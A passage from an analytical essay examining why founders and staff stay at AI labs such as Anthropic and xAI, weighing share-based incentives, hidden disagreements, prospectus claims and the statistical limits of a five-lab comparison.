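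The last explanation is money. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and about $1.5 trillion when it listed, a 24-fold rise in 20 months. In 2025 it offered to buy back up to $2 million in shares from each person who had worked there for at least two years, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. SignalFire also measured retention over two years, so employees who expected such an offer had a reason to stay that long. Former employees could sell too, so employees had less reason to stay after two years.

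Money explains the founders' behaviour less well, because they can keep the shares they already own if they leave. Financial Express reports that each founder's roughly 240 million shares include about 2.8 million in options and restricted stock units, which a company usually hands over only if the person stays. If nothing else depended on staying, a founder who resigned would give up about 1.2% of their stake, worth at most $209 million at the $74 a share assumed in the filing. That is a small loss for someone with more than $20 billion. A founder who resigned would also lose the vote in Founder LLC, which may matter more to people who think they are building the most dangerous technology in history.

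### Disagreement that retention doesn't show

Staff and founder retention rates don't measure disagreement among people who stay. Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs at Anthropic while publicly endorsing much of what Coxon wrote when he resigned. Disagreement among the founders could be even harder to see. If four of them outvoted three, all of the Class F share's votes would still go one way, and outside shareholders might never learn of the split.

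The rate also leaves out prominent recruits who join and soon leave. Tom Blomfield, a co-founder of the British bank Monzo, joined Anthropic in July 2026 to work on computing power and had left by late November, according to Tech.eu's *Tom Blomfield has left Anthropic after less than six months* (2026). His short stay suggests a poor match, but without an account of why he left, it isn't evidence of a quarrel.

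Much of the favourable account of Anthropic comes from the company itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes the prospectus, in which Anthropic claims a culture that promotes a "low-ego, truth-seeking environment". The company was asking the public to buy shares without any real say in how it is run, so it needed investors to trust the founders' judgement and their ability to work together. Its lawyers would have checked who works there and how many shares they own, but nobody can check "low-ego" in the same way. thezvi also thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety in the prospectus, in order to sound like a normal company. If that's right, the prospectus is a poor source on the disagreements that matter most to the staff.

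Anthropic's founders have also had plenty of money. According to figures thezvi takes from the filing, the company had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had about $131 billion. That was enough cash for its leaders to fund many of one another's projects, though cash may not have been the only limit. If revenue falls while the company is committed to paying hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power, they will have to choose between projects they can now afford to run at the same time.

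### Why five labs can't settle the question

xAI and Anthropic make a tempting comparison. Both began with many founders, competed for the same researchers and grew at a time when investors were throwing money at AI. One man controlled xAI, while Anthropic's founders shared power. It would be easy to conclude that leadership explains the difference.

But the two labs differ in other ways that could matter just as much. Musk recruited xAI's founders from several companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, so they hadn't chosen one another as Anthropic's had. SpaceX then bought the company. xAI was also struggling to attract users. According to Reuters figures cited by La Nouvelle Tribune, its chatbot's website received 3.4% of chatbot traffic in January 2026, compared with 64.5% for ChatGPT. When a lab is struggling, its leader has more reason to replace people and they have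 more reason to leave, so xAI might have lost its founders even under a gentler boss.

With only five labs, even a perfect match between dominant leadership and founder departures would prove little. Suppose the two labs with dominant leaders lost most of their founders and the other three didn't. There are ten ways to choose two labs out of five, so if two labs lost most of their founders by chance, they would be the two with dominant leaders one time in ten. Someone who tried five unrelated explanations would have about a 41% chance of finding at least one that fit perfectly. The actual pattern is less clear, since people disagree about whether Altman is a dominant leader or one who avoids decisions.

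Treating OpenAI, Anthropic and SSI as independent cases also counts the same conflicts several times. OpenAI's conflict partly explains Anthropic's harmony, because the resignations that reduced OpenAI's leadership gave Anthropic its founders. OpenAI lost one of its own founders when SSI was started.

Conflict, or its absence, could also affect growth in at least two ways. A lab known for having little conflict may attract more recruits, customers and investors, and so grow faster. Fast growth would then be associated with little conflict, and comparing labs would make growth look safer than it is. Trouble can also lead a lab to recruit, as when xAI hired two senior engineers from Cursor, a coding software company, while rebuilding after most of its founders had left.

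A much larger sample would help. Researchers would need about 350 founder-years from fast-growing labs and another 350 from slow-growing ones to distinguish a 6% yearly chance of a founder leaving from a 12% chance by the usual statistical standards, even if each founder decided independently. The five labs compared here have fewer than 200 founder-years in total.
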